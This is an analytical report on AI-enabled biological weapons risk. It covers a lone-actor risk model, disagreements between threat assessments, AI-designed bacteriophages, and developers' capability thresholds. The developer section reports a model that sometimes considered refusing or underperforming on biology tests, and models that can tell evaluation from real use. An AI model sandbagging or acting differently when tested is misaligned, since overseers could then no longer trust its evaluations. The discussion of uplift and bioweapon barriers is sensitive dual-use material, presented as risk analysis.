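Laboratory success is much less certain. An earlier panel of 12 experts gave highly skilled individuals a 55–75% chance of success and novices at most 5%. The survey by Williams and colleagues implied a chance of about 11% for PhDs and 1% for graduates. Righetti knew of no public study measuring how well novices do laboratory work, since Active Site had not yet reported its trial.

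For practical obstacles, such as avoiding detection, he looked at how often other difficult crimes succeed. His comparisons included terrorists' attempts to obtain unconventional weapons, where individuals seeking biological agents succeeded roughly 20% of the time, and sophisticated heists, where 18 out of 23 succeeded. His success rate for graduates is 26% in one table, 33% in another and 50% in the text. The 26% comes closest to reproducing his results. His summary table also mislabels these success rates as the share who would be caught.

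The weakest input is the share of people who would try. Righetti used past plots with biological agents to estimate about 0.01 attempts a year per million graduates. He also used plots to assassinate American presidents, which he put at about 0.1 per million, but that figure looks like a mistake. In his own appendix, he calculates a rate of one plot a year per 400 million people, or 0.0025 per million, based on 32 plots since the Second World War among an average of 175 million adults. He ends the appendix with a best guess of one in a billion for this input, a thirtieth of the rate he uses for graduates.

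Applied to all 20 million graduates, that rate implies 18 serious attempts in 30 years, whereas Righetti counted about two comparable cases. The rate looks high even though some attempts leave no public trace and people who could succeed may be more willing to try than those who could not.

The 20% chance of an epidemic combines three judgements: a 40% chance that a suitable known virus exists, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it then spreads. These multiply to 16%, which he rounds up to 20%. He withholds much of his reasoning for these judgements because it is sensitive, so outsiders cannot check it. To estimate deaths, he could draw on centuries of natural epidemics, but he had to assume that a deliberate epidemic would resemble them.

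### From the inputs to an annual risk

Multiplying the first three inputs for PhDs gives 150,000 × 20% × 65%, or 19,500 people who could carry out an attack. If 0.3 per million of them try each year, the chance of an attempt in a given year is about 0.6%. A fifth of those attempts would start an epidemic, so the annual chance of an epidemic caused by this group is about 0.12%. The same calculation gives 0.03% for graduates and 0.005% for everyone else, for a total of 0.15% a year.

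Righetti gives each input a range instead of just multiplying central values. A computer then draws from those ranges 100,000 times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. His median is also 0.15%, and 90% of the results fall between 0.02% and 1.4%.

Righetti then supposes that AI passes two tests. In the first, a randomised trial shows that AI raises the share of science graduates who can complete the laboratory work from 1% to 11%. In the second, graduates using AI write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. His estimate of the annual risk then rises to about 1.0% if no one adds safeguards. Active Site's trial did not find a rise in completion that large with mid-2025 models, and its exercises were easier than the work he has in mind.

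The ten points and the planning help produce only part of this increase, because Righetti changes other inputs too. People usually quote the result as though those two changes produced all of it. Recalculating with his central values shows how much each change adds.

| Changes, added one after another | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
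| PhDs' success doubles to 40%, and everyone else's rises to 1% | 0.68% |
| Graduates and everyone else become twice as willing to try | 1.1% |

The last figure is slightly above his simulated result of 1.05%. The ten-point rise alone accounts for only about a third of the increase. Much of the rest comes from assuming that people will be keener to attempt an attack once AI makes success more likely. That is plausible, but researchers can't test it with a trial of laboratory skill.

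The planning help doesn't appear in the table because Righetti leaves the success rate for practical obstacles unchanged. The less able people whom AI helps through the laboratory stage would presumably do worse at everything else, but he assumes that better plans roughly make up for this.

### Expected deaths

Righetti's estimate of expected deaths rises from 2,000 a year to 14,000, an increase of 12,000. Dividing this by the increase in probability gives the number of deaths per epidemic that the result implies:

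12,000 ÷ (1.0% − 0.15%) = 12,000 ÷ 0.0085 ≈ 1.4 million

This is well below the 2.5 million in his table of inputs, probably because 2,000 and 14,000 are medians of the simulated results, while 2.5 million is close to a mean. He puts 90% of epidemics between 100,000 and 10 million deaths. In a lognormal distribution, the skewed shape he generally uses, that range has a median of one million and a mean of about 2.7 million, because a few enormous epidemics raise the mean.

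An expected value is a mean, not a median, so the 12,000 is probably too low on his own assumptions. If the simulated results are also roughly lognormal, his published ranges imply means about four times the medians, and the increase would be closer to 50,000 deaths a year.

Very large epidemics also account for much of the average in the historical data. Most of Righetti's sources imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. In a second scenario, where AI or another tool also helps identify more dangerous viruses, he raises the average epidemic from 2.5 million deaths to 10 million. The annual probability rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000.

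### Which inputs dominate

This sensitivity analysis starts from the baseline of 0.15% and varies one input at a time across Righetti's 90% range for that input, holding the others fixed.

| Input | Range | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| PhDs who would try | 0.03 to 3 per million | 0.05% to 1.2% |
| Graduates who would try | 0.003 to 0.3 per million | 0.13% to 0.43% |
| Number of PhDs | 40,000 to 400,000 | 0.07% to 0.35% |
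| PhDs' laboratory success | 5% to 50% | 0.07% to 0.33% |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 10% to 40% | 0.08% to 0.31% |
| Graduates' laboratory success | 0.1% to 4% | 0.13% to 0.25% |

Uncertainty about how many PhDs would try changes the estimated risk as much as the entire AI scenario does. Epidemic severity does not affect the probability, but varying it across its range changes expected deaths a hundredfold. Laboratory trials with novices, the most expensive evidence in the field, inform the input at the bottom of the table.

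The trials matter more if AI works as the scenario supposes. PhDs account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk, but science graduates account for about three-fifths of the risk with AI. There are so many graduates that a small improvement in their skills adds hundreds of thousands of capable people.

Changing one input at a time also misses the combined effect of changing two. Righetti finds that expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if their willingness rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

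### When multiplying the steps misleads

Multiplying the probabilities of success at each step gives the right answer only if each probability applies to the people who got through the earlier steps. Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 each have a 50% chance of passing the laboratory stage and an independent 50% chance of passing the practical stage, while the other 900 would fail both. The average success rate across the group is 5% at each stage. Multiplying 5% by 5% predicts 2.5 successes, but the expected number is 25, because only the same 100 people can pass either stage. Righetti raised his estimates of practical success after reviewers of a draft pointed out this problem. One reviewer still found the two stages too intertwined to separate.

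A correlation between skill and willingness can also make the product too high. If the most skilled people are the least inclined to attack anyone, applying an average willingness to them overstates the risk. Righetti assumes that more skilled people are more inclined to attack, and gives PhDs ten times the rate of graduates. Four of his reviewers thought technical training made people less likely to radicalise, and two thought it made them more likely to.

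Splitting a risk into many steps can lower the estimate, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. If six steps each have a 90% chance, the overall probability is 53%, but a cautious expert who gives each step 70% arrives at 12%. Righetti warned his reviewers about this "multiple-stage fallacy" and let them override the product of their step estimates with a final overall estimate.

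An attacker may also have more than one way to complete a step. If three independent ways each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that using 20% for that step in a risk model will understate the risk.

Retries have a similar effect, but only when failure is due to chance. Someone with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. But if the 5% means that one person in 20 has the necessary ability and the rest never will, ten attempts are no more likely to produce a success than one.

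Righetti estimates success over a whole period of effort rather than per attempt. He assumes the number of people still trying halves each time the duration doubles, so 32% of those who put in one month last three months and 8% last a year. In the survey answers he used, 63% of the graduates' predicted successes came from people who kept going for at least a year. AI that helped only these people would reach few potential attackers. To raise the overall success rate substantially, it would have to help those who now give up after three to six months, or get more of them to continue.

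### False precision

Terrorism researchers have argued for years about whether to quantify such risks at all. The input that most affects the probability is close to a guess, even though a figure like 1.05% looks like a measurement. Righetti notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller came to vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism even though they used similar models.

One remedy is to use broad bands instead of exact probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a proposal to combine levels of severity with ranges of odds for events with little historical data. Bands are a fair way to report the level of risk, but they can hide changes in it. A band from 0.1% to 2% would contain Righetti's central estimates for both the baseline and the AI scenario, so it would not show the sevenfold increase between them.

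Defenders of explicit models reply that an unaided forecast relies on the same guesses without stating them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that analysts can use a model to combine test scores, expert judgement and records of past incidents. The reply is persuasive here. Righetti wrote down his inputs, so readers can find the slip over assassination plots or see how much depends on an assumed change in willingness, which they cannot do with a panel's median of 0.3%.

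Righetti also asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters to supply their own inputs. Their median risk estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, close to his own result. This only weakly confirms his result, because they had read his estimates and reasoning first. Their disagreements are more useful. For some inputs, two reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap. One reviewer expected a PhD to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as a graduate. If the factor is 100 and Righetti's figures describe PhDs, the AI scenario adds fewer than 2,000 deaths a year, not 12,000, because most of the people AI newly enables would cause much smaller outbreaks.

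The 90% range for the AI scenario is 0.15% to 13%, which overlaps with the baseline range. An error in an input such as the number of PhDs affects both scenarios, so the overlap does not mean that AI might make no difference in this model. As with the panels' forecasts, the ratio between the two probabilities is more reliable than either probability alone, although it still depends on how much AI changes people's willingness to try. Righetti's result is best read as a risk several times higher than a low and very uncertain baseline.

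### Groups and states

The model excludes any group of more than five people, so it would not have covered Aum Shinrikyo. It also leaves out state programmes, accidents, and agents such as anthrax that do not spread from person to person. Righetti suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems of this ability. That is right only if his estimate for lone actors is not too high, but his rates of willingness give some reason to think it is.

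He chose lone actors partly because they are the least able to succeed today, which leaves AI the most room to make a difference. Better-resourced groups and states may gain less from AI, but they could attempt attacks that a lone actor could not, such as a large-scale release of anthrax. A 1993 US government study estimated that such a release could kill between 130,000 and three million people in one city.

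Adding a fourth column to the table of inputs would not capture groups and states. Members of a group pool their skills, so one trained recruit can change everyone's chance of success, and a single decision by a leader sets them all to work. State programmes are too few for their intentions to be described with a rate per million. What a government does depends on its rivals, its fear of retaliation and its other weapons, and it can keep a programme going for decades after early failures. A model of states would need to start from evidence about particular governments, much of which is secret.

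## Why published threat assessments disagree

Three assessments of AI-enabled biological risk from 2025 seem to contradict one another. A committee of the US National Academies found that AI tools for biology could not design a new virus. Two researchers writing for RAND concluded that ordinary chatbots could already guide a motivated person in developing a biological weapon. A third group, drawn from universities, research institutes and AI companies, reviewed the published studies and found no immediate risk. Much of the conflict arises because the groups examined different things, but they also disagree about laboratory skill.

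### What each group found

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the National Academies, examines how much biological design tools add to what someone could do without them, and considers three harmful uses. The National Academies are private, non-profit institutions that advise the US government on science, and the Department of Defense sponsored the study (news release by Fuller, 2025, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*). The report found that the tools can already design toxins, though the resulting threat would probably be local. They might help predict particular traits linked to virulence (how severe a disease a pathogen causes), but they were of limited use for making existing pathogens more harmful. No available tool could design a virus from scratch.

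One reason was scarce data. AlphaFold learned from about 200,000 proteins whose structures scientists had already determined by experiment, but no comparable dataset exists for viruses. One repository holds more than 15 million genetic sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19, yet researchers have measured how the virus behaves for only a small fraction of them. Without those measurements, a model cannot learn which sequence produces which behaviour. The other reason was that someone has to physically build and test every design, and the National Academies concluded that better design software does not remove that bottleneck.

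In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) questioned three general-purpose LLMs from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about how to produce a known virus, and judged the guidance accurate. They argue that existing safety assessments understate the risk by wrongly assuming that weapons development requires tacit knowledge. They also fault benchmarks for overlooking how models can help both novices and people with existing skills. When they first released the paper in June 2025, they called for better benchmarks but conceded that it might already be too late for these to make much difference.

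For *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed existing evidence and ran no new tests. They looked at whether LLMs help people find information and plan an attack, and whether biological design tools help them make harmful biological agents. They found the research immature, often speculative and sometimes too poorly documented to assess. Of the four LLM studies they compared, one had no comparison group using only the internet, and two found no statistically significant uplift. The fourth, by Anthropic, reported "minor uplift" without full methods or statistics. The same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in three of the four. Peppin and colleagues called biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but said it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility.

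That review's first and last authors worked for Cohere, which sells LLMs, when they published it, so they had a commercial interest in its conclusion. This is a reason to check their reasoning, which is easy to do because the review relies on published studies.

### Six points of comparison

Two assessments conflict only if they answer the same question. Six details largely determine what question an assessment answers.

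| | National Academies | Brent and McKelvey | Peppin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which AI? | Biological design tools | Three general-purpose LLMs | Both kinds |
| Which actor? | Anyone from an individual to a state, with some expertise | Motivated people, both novices and skilled | Malicious users of LLMs; mainly states and experts for design tools |
| Which step? | Mainly design, with building and testing as the bottleneck | Obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work | The whole process, though most of the studies covered only information and planning |
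| Compared with what? | The same work without AI tools | Correct instructions | The internet and other existing tools |
| Over what period? | Tools available by early 2025, with a list of developments to watch for | Already, with models from 2024 | Models available up to early 2025 |
| Who bears the burden of proof? | Agencies should reassess when a named capability appears | Those who say the models pose little risk | Those who say AI adds to the risk |

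The last row is partly interpretation, because only Peppin and colleagues come close to stating a burden of proof outright. They quote Carl Sagan's remark that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

### Contradictions that disappear

The National Academies and Brent and McKelvey barely disagree, because an LLM can explain how to make a virus that scientists have already described even if no software can invent a new one. The Academies' committee excluded studies of general chatbots from its scope. The news release omits this, so someone who read only the release could easily take it as reassurance about ChatGPT.

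The committee also said that its report was not a formal risk assessment, which would need to consider intent and other factors as well as technical ability. It referred readers to a 2018 framework that covers how usable a technology is, how usable the result would be as a weapon, what the attacker needs, and how well others could limit the damage. The finding that the tools cannot do this yet therefore addresses the first of those four factors and doesn't establish that the risk is low.

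Brent and McKelvey disagree with Peppin and colleagues partly because they make different comparisons. Suppose a chatbot and a collection of scientific papers both contain correct instructions for the same task. A test of accuracy will show that the chatbot has a dangerous capability, but a comparison with the internet may show that it adds nothing, and both results would be correct.

Information that is online is not equally easy for everyone to find. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that there is a stark difference between asking a question and getting a complete answer, and searching for the pieces yourself and probably failing. If he is right, a fair comparison with AI has to give people internet access and see what they find, as the best uplift studies do, rather than just point out that the material is public.

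The dates of the studies also matter. None of the studies with human participants that Peppin and colleagues compared used a model newer than Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024. The later study of novices working at a computer found that LLMs made them about four times as accurate. The claim that LLMs give no meaningful advantage in finding information may have been fair for the models of early 2024, but it is out of date for the kind of biology problems those novices worked on.

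Timing can't explain all of the disagreement, because all three models that Brent and McKelvey tested were on the market when Peppin and colleagues published their final version. The review concluded that "current, publicly available LLMs" did not meaningfully increase the risk that someone could plan and carry out an attack. Brent and McKelvey concluded that some of those same models could already guide a motivated user towards a weapon. Someone who accepts both conclusions has to believe that accurate guidance makes almost no difference to an attacker. Peppin and colleagues come close to believing this because they think other steps are the real obstacle, but Brent and McKelvey do not believe it.

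### The burden of proof

Peppin and colleagues released a first draft in December 2024. The final version, in June 2025, added newer evidence, including OpenAI's statement that its "deep research" system could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It also quoted Anthropic's remark that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was starting to match or exceed human performance on several biology benchmarks. Their conclusion stayed the same, which was consistent because they were asking for evidence about the whole path to an attack and these results covered only part of it. For the same reason, no benchmark score would have been high enough to meet their standard.

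That standard is reasonable for an extraordinary claim, such as "Chatbots will let anyone start a pandemic." The claim that a model that troubleshoots better than most virologists will sometimes help a partly trained person succeed is much less extraordinary, and ordinary evidence should be enough to make it credible. Peppin and colleagues also rely on studies of 45 and 100 people that found no statistically significant uplift, which is weak evidence that there was none.

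If the burden of proof instead fell on developers, they would have to show that a model could not help anyone make a weapon, and they could never release one that knew any biology. The Academies' approach is better than placing the burden on either side because it names in advance the developments that should change people's minds, so both sides can later check whether those developments have occurred.

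A burden of proof is a rule for deciding what to do when the evidence is incomplete, and it shouldn't affect anyone's estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks a model has a 1% chance of enabling an attack can consistently call the threat unproven and still want safeguards. Peppin and colleagues may well be right that the evidence is poor, but poor evidence leaves the size of the risk uncertain and doesn't show that it is small.

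### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Much official reassurance has relied on the assumption that Brent and McKelvey challenge. OpenAI, as quoted in a 2024 draft by Peppin and colleagues, said that its o1 models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats because creating one "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". If the assumption is wrong, assessments that depend on it need to be redone.

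The case for the barrier comes largely from the history of weapons programmes. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of those programmes, is probably its best-known proponent. Peppin and colleagues cite her work in arguing that a weapons effort needs technical skill, scarce materials, staff and organisation. They also cite veterans of the Soviet programme, who said that anyone who had worked on bacterial genetics knew how complicated it was to produce a new strain. Lentzos, Koblentz and Rodgers, whom they cite as well, complain that people commonly overlook tacit knowledge when considering what it takes to develop pathogens.

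The argument is that trained scientists struggled even though states gave them money, equipment and access to the scientific literature, so a lack of written information was not what held them back. LLMs mainly supply written information, so they would leave the main obstacle in place.

The history is sound, but it may not match the task that now worries people. The Soviet remark was about creating a new strain, whereas Brent and McKelvey asked about a known virus. Peppin and colleagues themselves rate the barrier as high for some kinds of agent and only medium for others, in a table adapted from an earlier National Academies report. Skills also become less important as technology changes. A procedure that a Soviet team had to master may now be a service that a company sells, which is one reason the National Academies treat screening orders for synthetic genetic material as an important checkpoint.

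Even people who accept that the barrier exists disagree about how many people can overcome it. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. The central inputs in Righetti's later model imply that about 330,000 people could do the laboratory work without new help from AI: 30,000 with doctorates in biology, 200,000 other science graduates and 100,000 people with neither. The two figures don't measure exactly the same thing, but an elevenfold gap shows that the difficulty of overcoming the barrier is very uncertain.

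Brent and McKelvey answer the historical argument with other cases. In one, a Norwegian ultranationalist with no formal expertise carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb in 2011. They also review past efforts to write down how scientists produce viruses, which they take as evidence that words can convey how to do this kind of work. From these cases they derive "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, and argue that an LLM can describe each of them.

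The Norwegian case shows that a persistent amateur can teach himself difficult practical chemistry, but it is weaker evidence about biology. Danzig, who studied Aum Shinrikyo, made the same distinction between chemical and biological weapons. Brent and McKelvey also chose a case in which the amateur succeeded, and nobody knows how many others tried something similar and gave up.

The written procedures are weaker evidence than they seem, because trained people usually write them for other trained people. The test of the three LLMs has the same problem, because Brent and McKelvey asked the questions themselves. As with a benchmark, correct answers do not show that a novice would have obtained the same guidance or been able to follow it.

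The dispute is partly because people use "tacit knowledge" to mean two things. Some mean a skill that nobody can put into words, so a learner needs a teacher in the room. Others mean a skill that takes practice, which good advice can shorten but not replace. Brent and McKelvey's cases are fairly good evidence that much of the work does not need a teacher. But the need for practice can still be a barrier. If practice takes two years, most would-be attackers will run out of money, patience or luck first, however good their instructions are.

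Active Site's laboratory trial supports this middle position. Many novices learned to grow cells without a mentor, but very few finished the core sequence in the time available, even though some of the models were newer than those Brent and McKelvey had tested. The trial does not show whether the LLM users failed because they lacked skill or because the models misled them.

A third group in the next trial, with the internet and an experienced human mentor, could help answer that question. If this group did much better than the LLM users, even on exercises where the LLM's advice was correct, the difference would be a reasonable measure of what a person can teach and a chatbot cannot. If the two groups did equally well, the argument that a chatbot cannot replace a teacher would be much weaker, at least for those exercises. Testing the sceptics' claim that practice takes too long would still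 require a longer trial.

### AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria

Within six months, a study challenged the Academies' finding about new viruses. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, released a preprint describing complete virus genomes generated by AI models. The journal *Science* published the study in August 2026. The viruses are bacteriophages, or phages, which infect bacteria, not people, animals or plants.

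The models, called Evo 1 and Evo 2, work much like LLMs but predict genetic sequences instead of words. The researchers used a natural phage as their template, generated thousands of candidates and chose 302 to test, according to Watson's *KI-generierte Viren funktionieren im Labor*. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that they synthesised and assembled 285 of these, and that 16 produced working phages. Some of the 16 killed bacteria better than the natural phage did. A mixture of the new phages also worked against bacteria that had become resistant to the natural one, which is why the researchers see a possible use in medicine.

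The National Academies had recommended an "if-then" strategy for news of this kind. The Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute would name worrying developments in advance and reassess the risk when one occurred. One example in the National Academies report is an AI model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning a new virus able to reproduce. If such a model appeared, the report recommends that agencies assess the risk of someone using it to develop a weapon.

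The phages are new and they reproduce, so whether the trigger is met depends on the word "predictably". Wain-Hobson, a virologist and critic of risky research in his own field, doubts in *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm* that the word applies to the models. He points out that only 16 of the 285 designs (5.6%) worked, a rate he thinks nobody could have predicted, and asks whether that result should count as a success or a failure.

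He is right that nobody could have picked out the 16 in advance. But someone who needs only one working phage doesn't have to. If each design independently has a 5.6% chance of working, a batch of 80 has this chance of containing at least one success:

1 − (1 − 0.056)⁸⁰ ≈ 99%

The models cannot yet predict which designs will work, but a laboratory using them on this kind of phage can be confident that some will. The wording of the trigger does not limit it to viruses that infect people, so on the most natural reading the phage study meets it.

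Meeting the trigger calls for a new assessment, which could still be reassuring. The committee's main conclusion was that AI tools could not be used to design and build transmissible agents with epidemic or pandemic potential. This is narrower than the trigger, and the phages do not contradict it. Wain-Hobson gives a good reason to expect the next step to be harder. The researchers could train their models on 14,266 genomes from a single group of phages, but he argues that there would be far less useful data for a more demanding goal, and very little for traits that matter in human disease. Testing is also harder, because a laboratory can quickly see whether a phage kills bacteria but has no comparable test of whether a virus would spread through a human population.

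The 2025 report also made the broader claim that no available tool could design a virus "de novo", or from scratch. That claim now holds only if "from scratch" is defined strictly. One could argue in its defence that the phage researchers worked from a natural template. But Brian Hie, who led the study, said that the model generated the entire genome in one pass and that "we didn't add anything", as Kovac reports in *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried*.

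The National Academies also listed four kinds of progress that agencies should monitor. They have not all advanced equally.

| Development to monitor | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models that accurately predict how a pathogen spreads and causes disease | Researchers still discuss this as a future danger |
| AI design of infectious agents that can fully reproduce | Achieved for phages |
| Designs that need hardly any laboratory testing | Not achieved for phages, since 269 of 285 designs failed |
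| Better automated laboratories run by AI | Advancing |

The last row refers to work described in Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*. OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of producing a target protein by 40%. This falls far short of making a pathogen, but it involves the building and testing that the committee considered the main bottleneck. The committee said in 2025 that design software did not ease this bottleneck, but an AI system that also directs the experiments might.

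As precautions, the phage researchers used a harmless strain of bacteria and kept viruses that infect humans, animals or plants out of the training data. In a commentary that Kovac quotes, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University praised the decision about the data but warned that other people could partly undo it, though they said how easily was an open question. They want the law to require companies to screen orders for synthetic genetic material, which companies now do voluntarily. Wain-Hobson welcomes a recent US policy that, by his account, prohibits transferring AI-assisted designs into real pathogens. The policy may reduce the danger, but it is not the reassessment that the Academies recommended.

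### What named experts said in 2026

The sceptics of 2026 doubt different parts of the case for AI-enabled biological risk. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models told reporters that scientists were debating whether to publish risky biology decades before chatbots existed. According to the Argentine outlet El Destape, he thinks AI speeds up the search for information, but an attacker would still need materials, equipment and technical skill. François Belloux, a biologist, doubts that attackers would have much reason to choose biological weapons, because he considers them hard to aim and logistically complicated with or without AI. If AI or robots began to replace laboratory skill, that would weaken Bellamy's argument but not Belloux's.

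Jason Kelly, of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, tested whether GPT-5 could take control of a laboratory it was directing. It could not, because the staff refused to give it the substances it requested. This result is mildly reassuring about an AI system acting against everyone's wishes, but it isn't evidence about a human attacker who uses AI, because that person would willingly provide the substances.

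Olivia Scharfman of the Institute for Progress raised the possibility that an AI system could pay someone to do the physical work, which Kelly's test doesn't cover. She considers this a more immediate threat than a machine acting alone. Hiring a skilled person is an old way around the tacit knowledge barrier, and human groups can do it too. Steph Guerra of RAND would respond with several layers of protection, including tighter controls on sales of synthetic DNA and better surveillance for new pathogens, so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them.

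Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, distinguishes chatbots from AI models built specifically for biology, much as the National Academies did. He told The New York Times that the net effect of chatbots such as Claude on today's risk is "relatively limited", according to the Greek outlet Enikos, but he thinks this could change as biology-specific models improve. Researchers from several universities have warned that training models on data linking a virus's genes to traits such as transmissibility could make dangerous pathogens easier to create (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). The Academies' assessment was relatively reassuring, but it also named this kind of data as a trigger for reassessment.

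According to Wain-Hobson, Allison Berke of RAND answered "sure" when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* asked in July whether AI was capable of starting a pandemic. He objected that she could not know this, given how little data exists on the relevant viruses. But "capable" could refer to a model that invents a virus, a chatbot that advises a person who already has one, or an agent that directs a laboratory. His objection applies mainly to the first.

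### How to read two assessments that conflict

The six points can be turned into a procedure that works for any pair of assessments.

1. Rewrite each conclusion as one sentence that names the AI system, the person using it, the step it helps with, the comparison and the date. If the assessment doesn't supply one of these, leave a gap and do not guess.
2. Ask whether both sentences could be true. If they could, there is no contradiction to resolve, although one of the sentences may matter more for the decision at hand.
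3. If they could not, look for a factual claim that one side accepts and the other rejects. Then ask what observation would settle it and whether anyone has made that observation since the assessments came out.
4. Separate each side's estimate of the risk from its view of what to do. People who agree on the estimate may still disagree about who should have to prove what.
5. Check which models the evidence came from. A finding about models from 2024 can be correct and still say little about the models on sale now.

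Endy's view that AI's effect is relatively limited seems to conflict with a survey published in the same month as his remark. The Institute for Security and Technology asked more than 100 national security experts about AI and biological weapons. Bettelheim and Owens report that 70% believe AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop such a weapon, or will within two to three years.

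The two statements are compatible when written out in full. Endy was talking about chatbots, while the survey result covers AI in general, including the biology models that concern him more. He was also describing the present, whereas the 70% includes anyone who sees no effect today but expects one by 2029. On the reported wording, Endy could have been among the 70%. The survey result also doesn't specify how large a "meaningful" increase is, and a security official might call an increase meaningful when a biologist would call it limited. To find out whether they disagree, someone would have to ask Endy and the survey's respondents the same question, such as how much today's chatbots add to the annual risk of an attack.

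## How AI developers judge their own models

AI companies also make threat assessments, which they use to help decide which safeguards a model gets. The main developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards, and check new models against them before release. They publish their reasoning in system cards, the documents that accompany new models.

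### From tests to a decision

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, published in June, sets out the process in detail. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is on general sale with extra restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted partners can use Mythos 5. The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons:

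- **CB-1.** The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it to cause catastrophic harm.
- **CB-2.** The model can replace the scarce experts whom even a well-funded team would need in order to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic's staff begin by testing several versions of the model without human users, including a "helpful-only" one without the usual refusals. Experts from inside and outside the company then act as attackers and rate how much the model helps them. Small groups also use it in planning exercises. Specialists at the company write up the findings, and colleagues comment on them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, not the outside testers, then decides what the findings mean for the company's assessment of the risk.

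The planning exercises are much smaller than Active Site's trial. In one, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports that the model gave significant uplift, but a comparison group of three is too small to show much. If the exercise had been pass or fail and all three had failed, the true success rate for people like them could still have been as high as 63%, with 95% confidence.

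Anthropic's strongest sign that Mythos 5 might be near CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an LLM expert, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists beat all three teams with specialists, which suggested to Anthropic that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But every team had the model, so the exercise didn't test whether the specialists would have won without it. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. This implies that the teams worked about 36 times faster with AI, but only the time with AI was measured.

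The exercises also fit the CB-1 threshold less well than the other one, because CB-1 concerns people with basic training and the biologists and chemists who took part had doctorates. For known biological weapons, Anthropic relied on expert red-teaming and on tests of the model alone, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Its CB-1 finding therefore depends on experts' opinions about what less skilled people could do, and the virologists who forecast Active Site's results were poor judges of what such people could do.

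A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, could often distinguish a test from real use. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5 showed some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming on a small share of biology tasks. Anthropic judged the effect too small to change its conclusions, but any error of this kind would make the model look less capable than it is.

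### "We cannot rule it out"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. These protections included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous content, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. Its policy required stronger protections for a model that had reached a capability threshold, and also for a model that the company could not yet confirm was far enough below the threshold.

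OpenAI took a similar approach in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. The company treated the agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Neither company said that its model was dangerous. A developer can conclude that a model is below a threshold, that it is above it, or that the evidence is inconclusive, and the last two conclusions lead to the same safeguards. Suppose a company omits the safeguards only when it is at least 95% sure that a model is below the threshold. It will then apply them to a model with a 10% chance of being above the threshold as well as to one with a 90% chance. An outsider who sees only the safeguards can't tell how likely the company thinks it is that the model is above the threshold.

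Whether a company can rule out that a model is dangerous also depends on the quality of its tests. A company with poor tests should be unable to clear even a fairly weak model. Better tests might show that the model is dangerous, or that the precaution was unnecessary. Anthropic allowed for the second possibility in 2025, when it said it might remove or adjust the protections on Opus 4 if it later found that the model was below the threshold.

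The companies' wording has changed since then.

| Date | Model | Finding about biology | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Need for stronger protections not determined | ASL-3 protections |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | No definitive evidence of meaningful help to novices | Treated as "High" |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2, but "much less clear" than before | Almost all biology requests blocked in Fable 5 |
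| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Treated as CB-1; not CB-2 | Same ASL-3 protections as Claude Opus 4.8 |
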